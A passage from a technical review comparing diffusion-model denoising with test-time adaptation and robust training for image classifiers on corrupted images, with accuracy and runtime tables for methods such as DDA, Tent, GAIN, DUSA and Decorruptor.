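| DeepAugment and AugMix (ResNet-50) | 39.5 → 41.2 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 41.9 → 44.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.8 → 52.8 | 43.6 → 45.1 | 48.3 → 51.9 |

The gain is largest with the one-step average, as expected, because the classifier trained on those images. But accuracy also rises on untreated images, where there is no synthetic-domain gap to close. Clean accuracy barely changes (76.2% to 76.0% for ResNet-50). For a strong classifier, the diffusion model is more useful during training than during use. ViT-B/16 trained with DiffAug scores higher with no denoising (52.8%) than with either kind of denoising shown, and averaging in DDA's prediction adds only 0.8 points.

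Simply adding diffusion-generated images to the training set doesn't improve accuracy on corrupted images. Sastry and colleagues generated 50,000 extra ImageNet images in each of four ways, and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed between 17.8% and 18.0%. Adding 1.3 million images from Stable Diffusion, a much larger text-to-image model, gave 17.6%, although it considerably improved accuracy on drawings and other renditions.

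### Why training tolerates so much noise

DiffAug trains on estimates from every timestep, including those with enough noise to ruin an image at test time. That much noise does little harm in training because cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's output equals the true probability of each class given the image. If an estimate contains no information about the class, the best output is 0.1% for each of the 1,000 classes. The classifier can learn to give that output for such estimates without becoming less confident on good images, provided that it can tell the two apart.

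Training on denoised images can help because one-step estimates from heavy noise are blurred. Label errors are more common in poor-quality images, so the classifier can learn from the blur when to be unsure. Sastry and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of the predictions at each timestep. Classifiers trained with DiffAug became less certain as the noise rose. Classifiers trained without it were still not fully uncertain at step 999, where the image contains no trace of the original.

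This explanation implies that sharp but mislabelled images should be worse for training than blurred ones, and two further experiments support that prediction. When Sastry and colleagues replaced the usual one-step estimate with one from a better sampler, which gave somewhat crisper images, the AugMix classifier scored 23.0% on untreated images, down from 26.7% before any of this training. With a diffusion model that works on compressed images, whose decoder always produces a crisp picture, ResNet-50 gained 1.0 point instead of 3.0. SDA trains on sharp images denoised in many steps from step 500, and some of these images probably no longer show their labelled class. SDA's guidance limits this problem, but the remaining mislabelled images could be one reason why its gains level off.

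The high timesteps turn out to be the useful ones for corruptions. Sastry and colleagues fine-tuned the AugMix classifier for ten epochs on different ranges and tested it on untreated ImageNet-C images:

| Extra training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7 |
| Ten more epochs of AugMix alone | 27.1 |
| Estimates from steps 0 to 500 | 26.9 |
| Estimates from steps 500 to 999 | 30.3 |
| Estimates from all steps | 29.5 |

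Estimates from the lower half, where the picture is still recognisable, did not help here. They did help when the test images were clean and the classifier used the one-step average (76.2%, against 74.7% with the upper half), and they helped more on renditions. Across classifiers, accuracy on untreated images again improves most for blur, by 4.9 points, compared with 2.5 for noise and about 1 or less for weather and digital corruptions. This also fits the explanation, because a classifier trained on blurred averages has had to identify the class from coarse shapes.

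Newer work uses the diffusion network's internal activations, rather than its images, as a training signal. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) studies adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images. Huang and colleagues pass a lightly noised copy of each image through a frozen diffusion model and add a loss term that pulls the classifier's features towards the diffusion model's. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.3% on clean images and from 54.3% to 56.4% under attack. The diffusion model's activations depend less on fine detail than an ordinary classifier's, which might help with grainy noise, but Huang and colleagues report no results on common corruptions.

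To test whether training on noisy inputs is enough, one experiment replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. With this network as the guide, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 62.6%, compared with 64.1% with the diffusion model and 63.4% with no guide. So the diffusion model seems to learn something useful from the denoising task itself.

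### Updating the classifier during use

All these methods finish training before the first corrupted image arrives. The alternative is to keep adjusting the classifier as images come in, treating its own predictions as correct labels (pseudo-labels). Training on a wrong pseudo-label reinforces the mistake, so errors can build up. Denoising could help by making the predictions more accurate.

Raman, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Down the Noise*, built such a method, D-TAPE, on an earlier one called CoTTA. It keeps two copies of the classifier, a teacher and a student, and for each batch of images it does the following:

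1. Denoise each image with a diffusion model, guided by a low-pass filter as in DDA.
2. Have the teacher classify the original and the denoised image. If the teacher is more confident about the original, use only that prediction as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, average the two.
3. Adjust the student to match the pseudo-label, both on the image and on a randomly altered copy.
4. Move the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way towards the student's, so that a bad batch changes them only slightly.

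They tested it on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, with the 15 corruptions arriving one after another and no reset in between. The paper reports error rates, which convert to the following accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No defence | 56.5 |
| DDA | 67.0 |
| CoTTA | 83.8 |
| D-TAPE | 85.5 |

D-TAPE leads DDA by 18.5 points, but CoTTA, which uses no diffusion model, leads DDA by 16.8. The diffusion step therefore adds at most 1.7 points on average, and 0.9 in a second test where severity rose and fell gradually. It helps most where denoising works well, adding 5.0 points on Gaussian noise and 4.2 on shot noise. On brightness, D-TAPE is slightly worse than CoTTA.

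Accuracy fell sharply when both the confidence rule in step 2 and the averaging were removed, from 89.4% to 58.8% on low contrast and from 87.9% to 66.3% on fog. Raman and colleagues also measured how easily a simple linear classifier could separate each set of images from clean ones, with higher numbers meaning easier. Denoising cut this measure from 1.17 to 0.42 for Gaussian noise but barely changed it for fog (0.99 to 1.00) or contrast (1.29 to 1.31). Pseudo-labels from denoised images are useful only if the method can discard them when the denoising has failed, and here the teacher's confidence identified those cases fairly well.

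The order in which images arrive is a bigger risk. Guo and colleagues ran CoTTA with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C under 12 arrival patterns. It scored 33.1% when classes were well mixed and corruptions came one after another, but between 2.7% and 19.3% under the other 11 patterns, which included streams dominated by a few classes at a time. ResNet-50 scored about 18% without adaptation. SDA, which finishes fine-tuning before the stream begins, scored between 27.8% and 34.4% across all 12 patterns. Raman and colleagues didn't test D-TAPE on such streams, but it may fail on them too, since it updates its weights much as CoTTA does.

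## How does the method compare with other defences in accuracy and cost?

Denoising changes the picture and leaves the classifier unchanged. The main alternative, updating the classifier during use, now reaches much higher accuracy on ImageNet-C and takes far less time. Denoising still has an advantage when pictures arrive one at a time or in an awkward order, although recent methods have reduced that advantage.

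### Three ways to update a classifier

The simplest alternative defence is batch-normalisation adaptation. A network such as ResNet-50 has layers that subtract a mean from each channel of activations and divide by a standard deviation, using values stored during training. Image corruption shifts the activations, so the stored values no longer match them. The method recomputes the means and standard deviations from each incoming batch, without labels or training.

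Tent also recomputes these values, then takes a training step on each batch to lower the average entropy of the predictions. This step changes only the scale and shift settings of the normalisation layers, and the changes carry over to the next batch.

MEMO works on one image at a time. It makes altered copies of the image (usually 64), adjusts all the network's weights to lower the entropy of the average prediction over the copies, classifies the image and restores the original weights. GDA uses the same loss to adjust the image instead of the classifier.

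Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested the first two on CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200. At severity 5, recomputing the normalisation values raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%, and Tent raised it to 81.4%. In Raman and colleagues' test, DDA raised accuracy from the same 56.5% to only 67.0%. On these small images, recomputing the normalisation values gained more than twice as much accuracy as denoising. Each updating method lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the classifier already handled well.

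### When the order of pictures matters

Gao and colleagues compared DDA with Tent on ImageNet-C at severity 5, varying the batch size and the order of the images. In the table, "restart" means that Tent starts again from the original classifier for each corruption. Without a restart, a single network adapts across all 15 corruptions.

| Treatment | ResNet-50 (%) | Swin-T (%) | ConvNeXt-T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
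| No defence | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| DDA, any order or batch size | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Tent, restart, shuffled batches of 64 | 37.8 | 50.6 | 54.3 |
| Tent, restart, batches of 64 sorted by class | 10.4 | 7.6 | 30.5 |
| Tent, restart, one shuffled picture at a time | 11.4 | 25.6 | 35.6 |
| Tent, no restart, shuffled batches of 64, one corruption after another | 22.6 | 41.0 | 50.1 |
| Tent, no restart, shuffled batches of 64, corruptions mixed | 6.5 | 36.9 | 47.4 |
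| Tent, no restart, batches of 64 sorted by class, one corruption after another | 0.4 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| Tent, no restart, one shuffled picture at a time, one corruption after another | 0.1 | 3.0 | 11.0 |

With shuffled batches of 64 and a restart, Tent beats DDA by 8 to 13 points on all seven classifiers in the full comparison. When images are sorted by class or arrive one at a time, it scores below DDA on all seven and usually does worse than no defence. Mixing the corruptions hurts ResNet-50 most, because one set of normalisation values has to fit noise, fog and blur at once. On the mixture, batch-normalisation adaptation alone scored 10.3%, compared with 18.7% for the unadapted network.

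These Tent scores are for the online version, in which the network classifies each batch as it adapts. The offline version adapts to the whole test set before classifying it. With shuffled batches of 64, the offline version scored about as well as the online one on ConvNeXt-T (48.8% to 51.9%) but under 8% on ResNet-50. With single pictures or pictures sorted by class, it never exceeded 3%. The paper's main text presents the offline scores as online ones, so its main comparison makes Tent look worse than it does when run in the recommended way.

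DDA's scores don't vary because its output for a picture depends only on that picture, the fixed networks and the random noise. A mistake on one picture therefore can't affect another, but DDA also can't improve by using pictures it has already seen. After a thousand foggy photographs, it handles the next one no better than the first and needs just as much computation.

Unlike the original Tent, Gao and colleagues' version updates almost all the weights and adds a second loss that rewards varied predictions within a batch. That loss helps with shuffled batches but does harm when 64 pictures in a row come from only two or three classes.

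With a single picture, the two losses always cancel, because the added loss is minus the entropy of the batch's average prediction, and that average is then the picture's own prediction. Something other than the loss must then damage the network. A likely cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At the paper's settings for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, it would remove about 2.5% of each weight over the 50,000 pictures of one corruption, and about 31% over all 15 corruptions. That fits ConvNeXt-T's small drop in accuracy with restarts and its collapse without them. The single-picture rows are therefore weak evidence about the original Tent.

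The original method is less accurate than the modified one in good conditions. *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the original method with batches of 64. It raised the average accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 39.8% to 50.8% but cut that classifier's accuracy on snow from 36.4% to 4.6%. It also slightly lowered the average for two other classifiers.

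MEMO is a closer comparison for DDA because it also treats each image separately. It raised accuracy from 18.7% to 24.7% for ResNet-50, but lowered it by 1.5 to 3.6 points for Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-B and barely changed it for ConvNeXt-B. DDA scored 3.6 to 10.5 points higher than MEMO on all five models.

### Where accuracy stands in 2026

Newer updating methods have fixed much of what went wrong with Tent. One of the most recent is GAIN, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, tested on ImageNet-C with all 15 corruptions arriving in turn and no restart. GAIN leaves the network's weights alone. For each class, it keeps a running average of the internal features of pictures assigned to that class, and it makes a second prediction for each new picture from its distance to those averages. It then combines the two predictions:

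p_k ∝ s_k^(1−λ) · q_k^λ

Here s_k is the classifier's probability for class k, q_k is the probability from the running averages, and λ ranges from 0 (keep the original prediction) to 1 (replace it). GAIN chooses λ for each picture by estimating how much q would improve on s, allowing for uncertainty in the averages.

With ViT-B/16 at severity 5, GAIN raised accuracy from 44.2% to 61.9%. The gains are largest on corruptions where denoising fails. Accuracy rose from 42.3% to 72.6% on fog and from 8.6% to 61.9% on low contrast, probably because these corruptions shift the features of all images in a similar way. On the three kinds of noise, average accuracy rose from 47.7% to 59.0%. DDA does best on noise, where it raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 47.8% to 57.2%, so GAIN does at least as well there without a diffusion model.

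GAIN's results also weaken the argument that updating methods need large batches. GAIN scored 60.2% when it updated its averages after every picture, and reached its full accuracy with batches of 16. However, Zhang and colleagues' four test streams vary the order and mixture of corruptions, not of classes. GAIN favours classes that it has predicted less often, which could hurt it on a stream sorted by class.

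### Using a diffusion model to update the classifier

A diffusion model can also help without redrawing the picture. Li and colleagues' method, DUSA, starts from an identity about the score, the gradient of the log-probability of an image:

∇log p(x) = Σ_y p(y|x)·∇log p(x|y)

The score for images in general is the average of the scores for each class, weighted by the probability that the image belongs to that class. The same relation holds for predicted noise, which is proportional to the score. If a model can predict noise for a requested class, the correct class probabilities are the weights that make the combined prediction right. DUSA uses this to train the classifier during use:

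1. Add noise to the picture at step 100.
2. Take the classifier's four most probable classes for the original picture, plus two others chosen at random.
3. Have the diffusion model predict the noise once for each of the six classes.
4. Average the six predictions, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.
5. Update the classifier and the diffusion model to reduce the squared error between this average and the noise actually added.

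In DUSA, the classifier receives the original picture throughout, so denoising can't erase any detail. DUSA's noise level, step 100, is far too low to hide severe damage, but the method only needs a level at which the diffusion model's noise predictions are reliable.

Updating the diffusion model was essential for some corruptions. With the diffusion model frozen, ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on pixelated pictures fell from 42.3% to 9.6%. Updating both networks raised it to 70.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that pixelation is too unlike the diffusion model's training data, although DDA does well on pixelated pictures with a frozen model.

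The table compares results on ImageNet-C at severity 5. EATA is a version of Tent that skips unreliable predictions, and REM is a 2025 method that also works by lowering entropy. The undefended scores for ViT-B/16 differ because the papers used different trained copies, so the gains are more comparable than the final scores.

| Method | What it updates | Classifier | No defence (%) | With method (%) |
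|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | Picture | ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 49.4 |
| Tent | Classifier | ViT-B/16 | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| REM | Classifier | ViT-B/16 | 44.2 | 60.8 |
| GAIN | Final prediction | ViT-B/16 | 44.2 | 61.9 |
| EATA | Classifier | ViT-B/16 | 39.8 | 60.9 |
| DUSA | Classifier and diffusion model | ViT-B/16 | 39.8 | 63.1 |
| EATA | Classifier | ConvNeXt-L | 50.5 | 53.4 |
| DUSA | Classifier and diffusion model | ConvNeXt-L | 50.5 | 66.2 |

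The diffusion model's contribution varies a lot between classifiers. DUSA beats EATA by 12.8 points on ConvNeXt-L but by only 2.2 on ViT-B/16. DUSA gains far more on both than DDA does on any classifier as strong, but EATA gains only 2.9 points on ConvNeXt-L, slightly fewer than the 3.8 DDA gains on ConvNeXt-B.

### Robust training and stronger classifiers

Choosing a better classifier helps more than denoising, and adds little or nothing to the time per picture. ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scores 39.5% on ImageNet-C, almost 10 points more than an ordinary ResNet-50 with DDA. DeepAugment distorts training photographs by passing them through randomly altered image-processing networks. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B adds 26.9 points, and first training ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with about 21,000 categories, adds another 6.1.

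DDA's accuracy gain shrinks as the classifier improves, from 11.0 points on ResNet-50 to 3.8 on ConvNeXt-B. DDA raised the accuracy of the strongest classifier Gao and colleagues tested, ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-21K training, from 51.7% to 55.4%. Under its best conditions, Tent raised the same network's accuracy to 67.7%.

No ImageNet-C results appear to have been published for denoising in front of the leading image models of 2025 and 2026, so its value for them can only be extrapolated. The trend suggests a gain of three or four points at most, concentrated on noisy pictures. Even that would depend on averaging the classifier's predictions for the original and denoised pictures, since strong classifiers do worse on the denoised pictures alone. For those models, denoising probably makes sense only when heavy sensor noise is the main problem and the classifier can't be updated.

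A method can also combine training with updating during use. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, add small trainable adapters to a frozen vision transformer. They train the adapters to bring the network's internal features for a corrupted picture close to those for the clean original. During use, the method adjusts only 36 numbers, which set the strength of each correction. It resets them after every batch, so its results, like DDA's, do not depend on the order of the data. It can also run on single pictures.

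On CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of the benchmark, it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy at severity 5 from 61.6% to 78.2%, while Tent scored 61.2%. For each corruption tested, Sabour and colleagues had trained the adapters on the other 14. This is a limited test of unfamiliar damage, because the adapters tested on Gaussian noise had trained on the similar shot and impulse noise.

### Time per picture

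Gao and colleagues timed four methods on the same graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti, processing one picture at a time with ResNet-50.

| Method | Seconds per picture | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 0.7 | 24.7 |
| DDA with a faster sampler | 2.4 | 27.0 |
| DDA | 13.5 | 29.7 |
| DiffPure | 31.7 | 16.8 |

DiffPure takes the longest because it runs 150 steps, compared with 50 for DDA. Each DDA step takes longer, about 0.27 seconds against 0.21, because the guidance also requires backpropagating through the diffusion network. At 13.5 seconds per image, DDA would need almost eight days to process the 50,000 test images for a single corruption.

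The faster sampler, DEIS, approximates the reverse process with fewer, larger steps. It cuts the time by more than four-fifths and keeps three-quarters of DDA's gain in accuracy. That is a good trade for most uses, but DEIS still takes more than three times as long as MEMO. Ordinary classification is much faster than any of these. Oh and colleagues measured 0.004 seconds per picture for ResNet-50 on a newer GPU, and about 0.05 seconds for methods that update the model, such as EATA.

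### Decorruptor, a faster image editor

Oh and colleagues' Decorruptor, the editor trained on pairs of damaged and clean photographs, avoids most of DDA's computation by working on compressed pictures and taking fewer steps. It starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which learned from billions of captioned pictures, and the further training took two days on eight graphics cards. The damage in the training pairs came from mixing in fractals and other intricate pictures and from random alterations used in a standard self-supervised training method. ResNet-50 scored 30.5% on ImageNet-C when the editor had trained on both kinds of damage, 28.2% with the mixing alone and 20.4% with the alterations alone.

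Decorruptor starts from pure noise, so it has no starting noise level to choose. Instead, a guidance weight controls how closely the output follows the damaged picture, and this weight sets the trade-off between removing damage and keeping content. In the first version, the weight falls from 1.8 to 0 over 20 steps, so the layout follows the input closely and the final details are less tied to it.

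The second version needs only four steps, thanks to consistency distillation. A student network learns to jump from any point in the denoising process straight to the finished picture, and training penalises it when jumps from two nearby points disagree. One edited picture from this version gives ResNet-50 an accuracy of 27.5%, lower than the 30.5% from the 20-step version. But the editor is fast enough to make several different edits, and averaging the predictions more than makes up the difference. These times come from an L40 card:

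| Method | Seconds per picture | ResNet-50 (%) | ConvNeXt-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 18.7 | 45.6 |
| MEMO | 0.41 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| DDA | 19.5 | 29.7 | 49.4 |
| Decorruptor, 20 steps | 0.42 | 30.5 | 46.6 |
| Decorruptor, four edits of 4 steps | 0.14 | 32.8 | 48.6 |
| Decorruptor, eight edits of 4 steps | 0.25 | 34.2 | 49.8 |

The version with four edits runs about 140 times faster than DDA in this test. DDA took longer here than on Gao and colleagues' older card, so the two groups must have run it differently. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the advantage is clearly large. On a three-second video, Decorruptor took about 10 seconds and DDA nearly 20 minutes.

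With strong classifiers, the method is about as accurate as DDA, but its gains come from different corruptions. The table averages ResNet-50's scores by corruption family, and its DDA column comes from Yu and colleagues' smaller test.

| Corruption family | No defence (%) | DDA (%) | Decorruptor, four edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6.8 | 50.5 | 42.6 |
| Blur | 13.8 | 14.8 | 16.3 |
| Weather | 28.0 | 30.2 | 43.9 |
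| Digital | 23.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

Decorruptor raises accuracy on fog from 19.1% to 35.2% and on low contrast from 3.6% to 30.6%, while DDA improves neither. Training on pairs of damaged and clean pictures evidently teaches a network to remove damage that a plain diffusion model leaves in place as if it were part of the scene. Decorruptor does slightly worse than no defence on pixelation and JPEG compression, perhaps because working on compressed pictures loses some detail. Its gain on fog may also be limited to the benchmark's synthetic fog, since Oh and colleagues report failures on more realistic fog and on raindrops.

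Editing the picture can improve accuracy further when the classifier is also updated. Averaging in predictions for pictures from the 20-step editor raised Tent's accuracy from 43.0% to 45.5%, and that of DeYO, a later entropy-based method, from 48.6% to 49.5%. The gain was smaller for DeYO, the better updating method, as it was for better classifiers.

### Large pictures, small details and attacks

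Most of these diffusion models work at a fixed size, usually 256×256 pixels. Shrinking a photograph to that size rarely matters for recognising a dog, but it can make text unreadable. Lin and colleagues tested text reading on undamaged photographs after treating them with the Divide and Conquer purifier, shortened to four runs of the diffusion network. Accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points when they purified overlapping 256×256 tiles of the full-size picture, and by 35.7 points when they first shrank each picture to 256×256.

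The two results used votes over 20 and 8 draws, but this difference explains little of the gap, since even single draws on tiles lowered accuracy by only 10.8 points on average. On web-shop pages, where a vision-language model had to choose a product from five photographs, shrinking lowered accuracy by 16.5 points and tiling by 3.0.

Tiling makes computation grow with image size. A 960×540 web page needs about 15 tiles at Lin and colleagues' spacing, and a 12-megapixel photograph needs about 250. At DDA's 13.5 seconds per tile, that photograph would take nearly an hour. On a web page, replacing the original 200-step loop with the four-run version cut the time per draw from 45.6 seconds to 1.05 seconds, with the same loss of accuracy.

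Tiles don't protect text completely, because the noise still hides thin strokes within each tile. DDA's guidance would help little, since its thumbnail averages each block of 4×4 pixels and many letters have thinner strokes than that. Lin and colleagues tested purifiers designed to defend against attacks, so DDA's exact losses are unknown, but its higher starting noise level should make small text harder to preserve.

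Chen and Lu measured DDA's accuracy at 77.9% on clean ImageNet photographs but 1.4% on adversarially attacked ones. A defence tuned for corruptions can therefore be very weak against adversarial inputs.
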